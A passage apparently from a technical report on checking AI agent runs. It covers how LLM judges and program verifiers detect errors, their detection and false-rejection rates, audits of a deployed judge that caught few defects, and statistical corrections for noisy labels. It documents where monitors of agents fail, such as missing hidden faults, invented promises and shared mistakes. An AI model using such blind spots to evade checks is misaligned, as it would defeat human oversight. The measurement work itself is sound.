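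| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: d | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
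| Stops early | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% |

Paired discrimination is the column that exposes the problem. It subtracts the judge's rejection rate on the clean originals from its rejection rate on the faulty runs:

paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs rejected) − (share of their clean originals rejected)

For the four hidden faults, the reply-only judge read the same text in both versions and gave the same verdict in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare, so the difference is zero. Its rejections came from a general tendency to reject refund replies, with or without a fault. Among the clean runs, it rejected 23 of the 34 in which a refund was due and none of the 50 in which the order was too old, not refundable or not the customer's own. The last two hidden faults in the table can only happen when a refund is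 due, so this tendency makes their apparent d high.

Paired discrimination is d − f measured on matched cases, so a value of zero means the check is useless for that kind of error. Subtracting the overall f from the overall d without matching the cases can mislead. For the reply-only judge, this gives 61 − 33 = 28 points, while the paired figure is 16 points, because Mohammadi's program planted more of the faults in refund cases. A placement model still needs d and f separately, so test results should include both rates and their difference.

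When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it rejected all 200 runs with hidden faults and none of the 100 clean ones. With only 100 clean runs, the 95% interval for f, the rate of rejecting sound runs, reaches 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, precision (the share of rejected runs that are faulty) could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

Detection depended on the judge's instructions as well as the information it received. In a rerun, the judge received every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, and paired discrimination on the hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice.

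Even the step-checking judge was poor at comparing the reply with the evidence. In one run the reply ended by claiming that the agent had cancelled the customer's subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi tested the judge on four invented promises. It caught one of them, a voucher offered as an apology, in all 8 runs, and the other three only once in 42 runs combined. The average d of 18% therefore depends on how often the test includes the voucher.

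These rates also depend on the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, the judge's verdict changed on 111 of 400 runs. Its f fell from 33% to 23%, and its apparent d on the hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%. A developer who updates the judge's software should measure d and f again.

A bigger worry is that planted faults may not resemble the errors agents make themselves. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 support cases, and a rule-based program found faults in 13 of them, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops on the same software. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a solution, whereas the planted version always ended with a message that the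 agent was still looking into the case. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is large enough to make the planted figure look optimistic. Planted faults can show which kinds of error a judge cannot detect, but how realistic an average d over them is depends on how closely their mix matches the errors agents make.

### Auditing a judge in service

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a judge attached to a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers read complete conversations, including the agent's tool calls, and listed the problems. In one batch they found 9 recurring problems, of which the automated system had recorded 2 (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects and the system flagged none. Pooled over several batches,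 the system caught about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a rough guide because the batches counted different things.

The low figure describes the whole checking system, not just the language model's ability to notice errors. The judge scored every conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 such notes, 114 of them about problems with the order confirmation or the shopping cart. It filed 113 of those under brand voice because no category fitted better. None of this affected the pass-or-fail decision, which the developers had connected only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A placement model needs d for the complete system, from error to rejection, and here that was close to zero for errors that the judge often noted.

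Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the decision. That would raise d, but they did not measure f, which would probably be high, judging by their data. Two people independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15, the other in 9, and together they found 16 (20%). The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of the conversations it reviewed. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, then even if every defective conversation had a note, so did about 46% of the sound ones. The true figure is lower if both readers overlooked some defects, which is likely, since each missed defects that the other found. It would still probably be too high for a check that rejects every conversation with a note.

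Most of the defects that the judge missed can be recognised only by comparing several turns. In one conversation, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. Judging the agent's next reply requires looking back at what it proposed three turns earlier. The judge was better at catching defects visible in a single message, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language. A check that saves tokens by reading only the latest step may therefore have a reasonable d for slips but a d near zero for errors in the state that the agent carries along.

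The conversations are synthetic and include many difficult ones by design, such as cancellations and complicated dietary requests. Conversations with real customers would contain more simple errors, so the judge's d might be higher in normal use.

### Programs and language models as checkers

A program can check directly for errors that leave a trace in a file or database. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built programs that check whether an agent has completed tasks in 33 desktop applications, such as spreadsheets and browsers. Each task has about seven items to check. The programs agreed with human annotators on 113 of 120 finished runs (94%). A language-model judge that read the agent's actions and a selection of screenshots agreed on 95 (79%).

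For single checklist items the gap was smaller, at 97.3% against 92.2%. Because a task passes only if every item does, a few wrong item verdicts can make many task verdicts wrong. The judge typically missed errors that were visually tiny. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost right, but a program that reads the file finds the mistake immediately. These agreement rates don't show whether the 7 and 25 disagreements were missed errors or false rejections, so they give neither d nor f.

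The programs needed many repairs to reach that level. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a language model. The program was at fault in 76 runs, and an automatic procedure fixed 68 of these cases. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with human annotators on 85.2% of the 120 runs, only about six percentage points more than the language-model judge. A developer who writes a test script for an agent should expect similar faults at first and measure the script's f as they would for a judge.

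Wei and colleagues also generated the tasks so that programs could check them, and excluded 17 that needed a visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. The comparison therefore shows how well programs check tasks that suit them.

Programs either catch a given kind of error almost every time or never catch it. Mohammadi's rule-based checker rejected every run with any of four planted faults and no run with either of the other two, so its overall d of 67% depends entirely on the mix of faults. Adding a rule that required the steps in the scripted order caught all 50 cases of one of the two missed faults and rejected no clean runs. But the new rule also rejected 27 of the 47 real agent runs that the other rules had passed. Many of these agents had escalated a case twice or without checking eligibility, and it is debatable whether all of that was wrong.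 An f measured on runs that follow the script perfectly is a poor guide to how often the checker will reject sound work by agents that reach the goal in their own way.

When agents operate websites, success is often visible only on screen, so developers rely on language models to check screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three such verifiers with human verdicts on whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The paper counts success as the positive result, so its false-positive rate is 1 − d and its false-negative rate is f. The table converts its figures to d and f.

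| Verifier and its model | d, 140 runs | f, 140 runs | d, 106 runs | f, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and looks separately for unwanted side effects such as an extra item in the shopping cart. They developed it on the 140 runs, so the results on the other 106, which came from a different benchmark and were labeled by outside annotators, are a fairer test.

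The Universal Verifier has the highest detection probability (d) in both sets, but it also rejects almost a third of successful runs. In the simplest retry model, a false rejection rate (f) of 31% means that an agent that always succeeds would still need 1.45 attempts per task on average. On the 106 runs, acceptance by the Universal Verifier multiplies the odds that a run is wrong by 0.12, compared with 0.68 for the older WebVoyager judge, so the extra attempts may be worth it if a failed run does serious damage.

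Putting a stronger model inside an older verifier made it stricter but not always more accurate. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge rejected more failed runs but also more successful ones, and its d − f fell from 45 to 36 points in the first set and from 48 to 45 in the second. The WebVoyager judge's d − f rose by 15 points in the first set and 26 in the second.

Some rejections counted as false may be correct, because people overlooked the error. After the outside annotators had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Either the verifier had found real faults or the annotators deferred to it. Correcting d and f for doubtful labels is a separate problem.

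The two sets also show why F1 can't be compared across datasets. The Universal Verifier's F1 is 0.81 on the first set and 0.65 on the second, although its d and f are similar on both. Most of the difference comes from the agent's success rate, which the published figures imply was about 58% on the first set and 17% on the second.

### What happens over a whole run

Even a low false-rejection rate per check can make a false rejection likely over a whole run. If each check in the 16-step invoice workflow has an f of 10% and the checks are independent, a run with no errors has an 81% chance of at least one false rejection when a check follows every step, and 34% when a check follows every fourth step. With a check after every step, an agent that just redoes rejected steps needs about 11% more attempts, but a system that stops the run or calls a person after a rejection interrupts about four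 out of five sound runs.

To keep the chance of any false rejection below 10% over 16 checks, the false-rejection rate f would have to be at most 0.7%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes more than 450 sound cases with no false rejections, and Mohammadi's step-checking judge was tested on 100 sound cases.

Real false rejections are not independent. The reply-only judge rejected 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and none of 50 clean escalations, so its average f of 33% fits neither group. The retry formula predicts about 1.5 attempts for a sound run, but it assumes an independent verdict on each attempt. A judge with its randomness turned off normally gives the same verdict on the same text, so a correct refund that was rejected once would be rejected again if the reply stayed the same. A system with retries therefore needs a retry limit, and someone or something else to decide once that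 limit is reached.

A judge that misses a fault once also tends to miss it again. Mohammadi ran the step-checking judge three times on each run, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. This tripled the cost and did not measurably improve detection. Of the 50 runs with an invented promise, the majority verdict missed 42, and all three passes missed the fault in 32 of these. A single pass had caught 18%, so three independent passes would have had a 45% chance of catching the fault at least once, but the observed rate was 36%. Rejecting a run whenever any pass objected also doubled f from 1% to 2%.

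Whether two checks miss the same errors can considerably affect a placement model. In the invoice example, a second, independent check lowered the share of wrong steps among accepted ones from 2.3% to about 1%. If the second check instead misses three quarters of the errors that the first one missed, the share falls only to 1.9%, but the agent still has to run both checks and has more sound steps rejected.

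A judge that uses the same model as the agent may also miss more errors, because a model that writes a wrong answer may accept the same answer when checking it. There is little direct evidence of this in agent runs. In Mohammadi's 60 support cases, the same model was both agent and judge, and the step-checking judge caught 6 of 13 faults. That is consistent with shared mistakes, but the faults also differed from the planted ones, and no other model judged the same runs. Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic experiments and the repeated misreadings in the Towers of Hanoi run show a related effect, in which one model's errors recur on the same input. A developer could test for shared mistakes by having two different models judge the same natural errors and comparing how many each one misses. Until then, it is safer not to multiply the miss rates of an agent's own model as if they were independent.

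### Limiting false alarms over a run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to limit false rejections over a whole run. It works with any checker that gives a score after each step, such as an estimated probability that the run will succeed. The method is needed because each additional step gives a sound run another chance to score below a fixed threshold and be stopped, so a threshold that is safe for one check is not safe for twenty.

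E-valuator looks at the whole sequence of scores so far and compares how common such a sequence is in failed and in successful runs. This ratio, M, comes from a set of earlier runs whose outcomes are known. For each step, a simple classifier learns the probability g that a run with these scores will succeed. If the share of successful runs in the calibration set is p, then

M = (1 − g)/g × p/(1 − p)

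Suppose that 80% of invoice runs succeed, but only 30% of runs with the scores seen by step 8 do. Then M = (0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2) = 9.3, so these scores are about nine times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

The method sets the threshold using successful runs from a separate part of the calibration set. It records the highest value of M in each run, picks a threshold that only a chosen share of successful runs, say 10%, would ever exceed, and adds a margin for the small sample. Because the highest value is taken over all steps, the limit on rejecting successful runs holds for the whole run, however long it is. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, setting the threshold takes at least 49 successful runs for a 10% limit and at least 116 for a 5% limit. With fewer, the method never rejects anything. In their experiments, a few hundred calibration runs were enough.

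On HotpotQA, the look-up questions, they set the limit at 40% and compared several rules.

| Rule | Failed runs stopped (d for the run) | Successful runs stopped (f for the run) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Raw score with a threshold from the calibration set | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The raw score's false-alarm rate, f, exceeded the 40% limit. Setting a proper threshold for it kept f low but let most failed runs continue. E-valuator caught nearly as many failures as the raw score with about half the false alarms, though its f of 31% is still high for a sound run.

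Early stopping also saves tokens. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator with a limit of 30% stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. At one setting on MATH, the system used 84% of the tokens it used without stopping, but its accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because the experiment did not restart stopped runs. The other rules based on raw or adjusted scores needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy.

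For check placement, the method has the practical advantage of needing only a pass or fail for each calibration run. A run in which the agent repaired its own error counts as a success, which matches the definition of a lasting error. But the method does not identify the step that went wrong, so it gives no point to roll back to. The guarantee also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. A run that continues after a rollback contains a rejection and a second attempt, so a developer who wants to use the method with rollback would have to include such runs in the calibration set. No threshold can separate failed runs from successful ones if the checker gives both the same scores, as the reply-only judge did for hidden faults.

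## How can a rate be corrected when the labels are unreliable?

A language-model judge can label far more agent steps than people can. But its flag rate, the share of steps it rejects, can differ from the error rate because it includes sound steps rejected by mistake and leaves out wrong steps the judge accepted. A short formula corrects for both if the judge's detection probability d and false-alarm rate f are known. In practice, d and f are estimated from small samples, so the corrected rate is much less certain than the number of judge labels suggests.

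### From flag rate to error rate

A judge's flags come from two sources. A step is wrong with probability e, and the judge then rejects it with probability d. A step is sound with probability 1 − e, and the judge rejects it anyway with probability f. Adding the two gives

flag rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f = f + e × (d − f)

and solving for e gives

e = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The table shows the result for a judge that flags 10% of steps and has a d of 0.6.

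| False-rejection rate (f) | Corrected error rate (e) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13.8% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% |
| 0.10 | 0% |

A judge that rejects 5 of 100 sound calibration steps could have an f anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so a test of that size can't distinguish between the three rows. Errors in d change the estimate less, because they affect only the wrong steps, while errors in f affect all the sound ones. At a true error rate of 5%, a small error in f moves the estimate 19 times as far as an equal error in d. With f at 0.05, changing d from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the estimate from 9.1% to 11.1%, and changing it to 0.7 lowers it to 7.7%.

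The uncorrected flag rate is too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1, false flags and missed errors cancel at an error rate of 25%. Most of the per-step rates estimated so far are well below that, so such a judge would make an agent look worse than it is.

The judge for the coffee-ordering agent had the opposite problem and rejected almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if their system had flagged 10% of conversations, the true share of defective ones would be between 29% and 56%. This range is only illustrative, because they assumed an f between 0 and 5% and took d from a count of recurring problems, not of single conversations. For the batch in which the system flagged none of 100 conversations, the correction can return only zero or a negative number. If d were known to be 20%, finding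 no flags in 100 conversations would still be compatible with a defect rate of up to 15%. At a d of 5%, the limit would be 59%. Because d was near zero here, the defect rate can't be inferred from the absence of flags.

The formula returns the share of wrong steps among all the steps judged, which may not be the e that a placement model needs. If the human labels behind d and f count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong, the result will be closer to the 30% on tau2-bench than to the 4.5%. A developer can avoid this by having the judge assess finished runs and measuring d and f on finished runs too. For example, if the judge rejects 40% of the invoice reports, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the formula gives a failure rate of 37.5%. Over 16 steps, that corresponds to a constant error rate of 2.9% per step.

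### How certain is the corrected rate?

The interval around the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in d and f as well as in the flag rate. Lee and colleagues' formula, without its small-sample adjustments, gives

standard error of e = sqrt( r(1 − r)/n + e² × d(1 − d)/w + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/s ) / (d − f)

where r is the flag rate, n the number of steps judged, and w and s the numbers of wrong and sound steps in the calibration set.

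Suppose the judge flags 10% of 10,000 steps, and its detection rate d = 0.6 and false-positive rate f = 0.05 were estimated from 100 wrong and 100 sound calibration steps. The corrected error rate is 9.1%, plus or minus 1.1 points if the interval reflects only the sampling error in the 10,000 verdicts. Including the uncertainty in d and f widens the interval to plus or minus 7.3 points, or roughly 2% to 16%. The uncertainty in f accounts for 93% of the variance, so having the judge label more steps would hardly narrow the interval.

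A better split of the calibration labels helps a little. With 37 wrong and 163 sound steps, the margin falls from 7.3 to 6.2 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten cases of each kind and using it to decide how to divide the rest. The choice of calibration steps must not depend on the judge's verdicts. If annotators look only at the steps the judge flagged, they learn its precision but nothing about the errors it missed.

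Weak judges are almost useless for this correction because it divides by d − f, which is small when the judge is weak. With a true error rate of 5%, f = 5% and the same 100 wrong and 100 sound calibration steps, the margin of error is 5 percentage points at d = 0.9, 7 at 0.6, 16 at 0.3 and 41 at 0.15.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports gaps between d and f that cover almost this whole range. It tested two judge models on answers that two other models gave to mathematics and biology exam questions. The gap was 0.67 for one judge on one model's mathematics answers. For the other judge on the other model's biology answers, it was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because that gap might be zero, the judge provides no usable correction for those answers.

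Correcting the rate can make the estimate worse. With e = 5%, d = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the raw flag rate is 6.25%, only 1.25 points too high, while the corrected rate has a margin of 16 points. The raw rate is close only because the judge's missed errors and false flags nearly cancel, which a developer can't know without knowing e.

### Adding human labels from the same runs

Another approach is to estimate the error rate from human labels on a random sample of the steps that the judge labels, and to use the judge only to make that estimate more precise. Suppose people label 300 random steps and find 27 wrong. The judge flags 33 of the 300, including 18 of the 27 wrong ones, and flags 10% of another 10,000 steps that people have not labelled.

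Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the judge's flag rate on the 10,000 steps and corrects it by the difference between people and judge on the 300:

e = 10% + (9% − 11%) = 8%

A tuned version, PPI++, starts with the human rate and gives the judge a weight λ that depends on how closely its verdicts follow the human labels:

e = 9% + λ × (10% − 11%)

Here the best λ is about 0.5, which gives 8.5%. With λ = 0 the method ignores the judge, so a useless judge does little harm.

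A third method, based on the efficient influence function, replaces each verdict with the chance that a step with that verdict is wrong. In the sample, 18 of the 33 flagged steps (55%) and 9 of the 267 accepted steps (3.4%) were wrong. Applying those shares to all 10,300 steps gives an error rate of 8.5%, as before. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, this method, tuned PPI and maximum likelihood (which fits e, d and f together) are equally precise in large samples. They also prove that plain PPI is less precise, and the Rogan–Gladen correction less precise still.

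The next table applies the published variance formulas to the example, assuming true values of e = 9%, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05. The last column gives the number of random human labels needed for the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 human labels alone | 9.0% | 3.2 | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen, d and f from the 300 steps | 7.4% | 5.3 | 110 |
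| Plain PPI | 8.0% | 3.3 | 290 |
| Tuned PPI, influence function or maximum likelihood | 8.5% | 2.8 | 410 |
| Maximum likelihood with d and f known exactly | 9.1% | 1.0 | 3,100 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the 10,000 verdicts. Even the best practical method makes them worth only about 110 extra human labels. The gain would be smaller if errors were rarer. At e = 1%, the same judge would reduce the variance by about 6%, because most of its flags would be false.

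*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance, and derives the condition under which a Rogan–Gladen type of test beats one that uses human labels alone. When the tolerance and the true rate are both near 9%, the judge needs a d above about 0.86 if f is 5%, or above about 0.7 if f is 2%. In the paper's experiments, PPI usually did better than the paper's own test, especially with poor judges. No practical method came close to a test given the exact values of d and f. The last two rows of the table show the same gap.

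Chen and colleagues' simulations support this ranking. Each simulation had 2,000 cases, with a true rate from 10% to 90% and labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the cases. With symmetric judges of 60% to 80% accuracy, tuned PPI and the influence function typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI did. At 60% accuracy, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best ones.

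They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 comparisons, 10% of them with human votes. The best methods gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, almost the entire possible range. The true rates were near 50%, and the simulations included no rates below 10%. For an agent that goes wrong in 1% of its steps, a random sample of 200 steps would contain about two errors, too few for these large-sample formulas to be reliable.

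Constrained maximum likelihood is meant to recover some of the accuracy lost when the judge's error rates aren't known and have to be estimated. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits e, d and f together but keeps d and f within ranges estimated from the human-labelled cases. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods. Splitting the cases by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. If the ranges are wrong, the method has a bias that more data won't remove, so the unconstrained fit is more accurate when there are many labels. The analysis also confirms that errors in f cause most of the bias when failures are rare.

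The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when nobody can label a random sample of the new runs. Lee and colleagues show that when errors are more or less common in the calibration set than in the new cases, PPI becomes biased but the Rogan–Gladen correction does not, as long as d and f stay the same. The correction can therefore use planted faults or a calibration set with extra wrong steps, provided the judge does as well on those as on real errors.

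Annotators can label some kinds of step more often than others, as long as they choose steps at random within each kind and the calculation corrects for the unequal sampling. In the example, accepted steps are nearly always sound, so labeling one adds little information. If annotators use 66 of their 300 labels on flagged steps, about twice as many as those steps' share of the total would give, the margin falls from 2.8 to 2.6 points. The same labels also give estimates of d and f.

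Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend this kind of random audit as the default because it stays unbiased even if the model of the judge's mistakes is wrong. They also warn against recomputing an ordinary 95% interval after every case and stopping once it looks narrow enough. In 200 simulated audits, which used no live judges or agents, such intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of audits. Intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

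### Estimating without trusted labels

Without trusted labels, the agreement between several imperfect raters still provides some information. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model that gives each rater its own error rates and estimates them from the pattern of agreement. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the model assumes raters are independent once the true label is fixed. Under this assumption, two judges may both flag a step because it is wrong, but one judge's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

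Suppose three judges each flag 995 of 10,000 steps. If their flags were unrelated, any two judges would have about 99 in common. If they share 347 instead, under the independence assumption the excess can come only from real errors. Ameur and colleagues show that three judges are enough to solve for the error rate:

e(1 − e) = 1 / (4 + T²/(c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃))

Each c is the share of steps that two judges both flag, minus the product of their flag rates. Here each c is 0.0248. T measures the same kind of excess for all three judges, and is 0.0112 if all three flag the same 196 steps. The right-hand side is then 0.082, so e is 9%, and each judge's d and f can be calculated from the same numbers. Two judges aren't enough, because they provide only three observed quantities for five unknowns.

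This method underestimates the error rate when the judges share blind spots. Suppose 900 of the 10,000 steps are wrong, but no judge recognises 300 of the errors, so the judges flag those steps no more often than sound ones. Each judge catches 90% of the other 600. The verdicts then look exactly as they would with only 600 errors, so the model returns an error rate of 6% instead of 9%, and a d of 90% for each judge instead of 62%. Shared false alarms raise the estimated error rate, because sound steps that all the judges reject look like errors. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the estimated error rate is 49.8% and the true rate is 47.5%. In their simulations, stronger dependence between the judges raised the average error of the label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while a human audit of 10% of the cases kept the average error at or below 1 point.

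Language models share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 51 test items on which all nine judges were wrong. The Dawid–Skene model was no real improvement on a majority vote in that paper, scoring 70.7% against 72.0% on one dataset and 89.5% against 88.7% on another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they pass wrong answers that they would also have given. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that language models reviewing cancer research papers tended to list similar limitations, while human experts' lists complemented each other.

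A panel of judges can still be useful if some trusted labels exist. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a small labelling budget is usually better used to calibrate the whole panel than to select the most accurate judges.

With two human reviewers, a simpler method is capture–recapture, which *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces back to counts of fish and waterfowl. If the reviewers work independently and everything they report is a real defect, the share of the second reviewer's defects that the first also found estimates the first reviewer's d. The total is then

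total defects = (found by reviewer 1 × found by reviewer 2) / found by both

Two readers in Zhang and colleagues' study checked the same 80 conversations. The first found defects in 15, the second found defects in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. The estimated total is 15 × 9 / 8 = 16.9 defective conversations, or about 21%. The readers found 16 between them, so the estimate suggests that they missed only about one. It also gives a detection probability d of 89% (8 of 9) for the first reader and 53% (8 of 15) for the second.

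These figures are probably too optimistic, because some defects are harder to spot than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious defects, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 22 defects, 17 of which the other also finds, so the formula gives 28 defects instead of 40. Almost all the defects they both find are obvious ones, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

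False reports, by contrast, raise the estimate. Zhang and colleagues judged that in 7 of the 8 conversations where the readers disagreed, one reader had missed a real defect. Leaving out the eighth as a false report lowers the estimated total to 15 or 16.

Some versions of capture–recapture allow for defects that are harder to find than others, or reviewers who are better at finding them, as *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes for software testing. These versions need more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four. The reviewers must also work separately. Capture–recapture on the AgentProcessBench labels would underestimate the number of errors, because both annotators started from the same suggested labels.

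## What does a check cost in tokens, money and time?

The check cost c, counted in agent steps, is easier to measure than e, d or f, because software records the tokens and duration of every model call and nobody has to label anything. But its value depends on whether a developer counts tokens, money or seconds. Published figures also tend to combine the cost of the check with the cost of whatever follows a rejection.

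### The parts of the bill

Model providers charge by the token, with different prices for reading and writing. The price of one check is

check cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price + tool costs

A check's input is everything the checker reads, which may be only the latest step or the whole history. Its output includes any reasoning the model writes before its verdict. Running a test or looking something up adds tool costs. Cached input is text the model recently processed, which the provider has kept in a reusable form. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the provider charges much less for that part.

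*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports the token counts and average bills of seven checker set-ups that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices of $10 per million new input tokens, $1 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens reproduce six of the bills to within 15%. The seventh is only two cents, so rounding affects it more. The examples below use these estimated prices, which developers should replace with the provider's current prices.

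Suppose the invoice agent has a longer, 50-step job. It starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 1,500 tokens, of which the agent writes 500 and a tool returns 1,000. At step 5 the agent reads 11,000 tokens, and at step 50 it reads 78,500. The checker has its own 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes 500 tokens. It reads either the whole history, including the step it is checking, or only that step and a short description of the task. The second option comes to 3,000 tokens in all.

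| Set-up | Step 5: agent step | Step 5: check | Step 5: c | Step 50: agent step | Step 50: check | Step 50: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching, check reads whole history | 13.5¢ | 16.0¢ | 1.2 | 81.0¢ | 83.5¢ | 1.0 |
| No caching, check reads one step | 13.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 0.4 | 81.0¢ | 5.5¢ | 0.07 |
| Agent and checker cached, check reads whole history | 5.0¢ | 5.2¢ | 1.1 | 11.7¢ | 12.0¢ | 1.0 |
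| Only agent cached, check reads whole history | 5.0¢ | 16.0¢ | 3.2 | 11.7¢ | 83.5¢ | 7.1 |
| Only agent cached, check reads one step | 5.0¢ | 5.5¢ | 1.1 | 11.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 0.5 |

If the checker reads everything the agent reads and gets the same discount, c stays close to 1 throughout the run. If only the agent gets the discount, a check of the whole history at step 50 costs as much as seven steps. The checker can easily miss the discount. A cache works for only one model, so a checker that runs on a different model can't use the agent's cache. Providers delete caches after a while, so a checker that runs rarely may find that its own has been deleted. If the checker's prompt begins with something that changes each time, such as the time of day, nothing after that point matches the cached text.

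At e = 0.05 with perfect checks, the best spacing between checks at step 50 is about nine steps when c is 7.1 and about three when c is 0.5. But the check with c = 0.5 misses errors that are visible only in the history.

The cached figures assume a check after every step. If the checker runs every five steps instead, it has 7,500 new tokens to read, and c at step 50 rises from 1.0 to 1.5. This is the growing check cost mentioned earlier for LLM judges, but caching keeps the growth to about 0.12 in c for each extra step between checks.

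A checker's reasoning can cost more than its reading. If it writes 4,000 tokens before its verdict instead of 500, the cached check of the whole history costs as much as 4.6 steps at step 5 and 2.5 at step 50. Reasoning also takes time. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on spotting invented references in scientific papers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, took a median of about 19 seconds per reference, while models that answered directly took between 1 and 10 seconds.

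### Direct cost and caused cost

The direct cost of a check is the tokens, money and time the checker uses. The agent also uses more of all three when a check rejects its work, because it redoes the work and may have to read the rejection message in every later step.

The cost formulas already include retries, so c should be only the direct cost of a check. In the earlier example with e = 0.05, d = 0.6, f = 0.1 and c = 1, each accepted step cost 2.29. One unit of that was for the step and another was for its check. The remaining 0.29 came from repeated steps and their checks, and false rejections caused about three quarters of it. A developer who sets c to the increase in the whole bill after adding checks counts the retries twice.

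The formulas leave out the cost of rereading a longer context. Suppose a rejected attempt and the checker's comment add 2,000 tokens to the conversation at step 5, and the agent rereads them in each of the 45 remaining steps. This costs 9 cents with caching, nearly twice the price of the check, and 90 cents without caching. Returning to a saved state from before the attempt avoids most of this cost, but the agent still needs a short note on what went wrong, or it may repeat the attempt.

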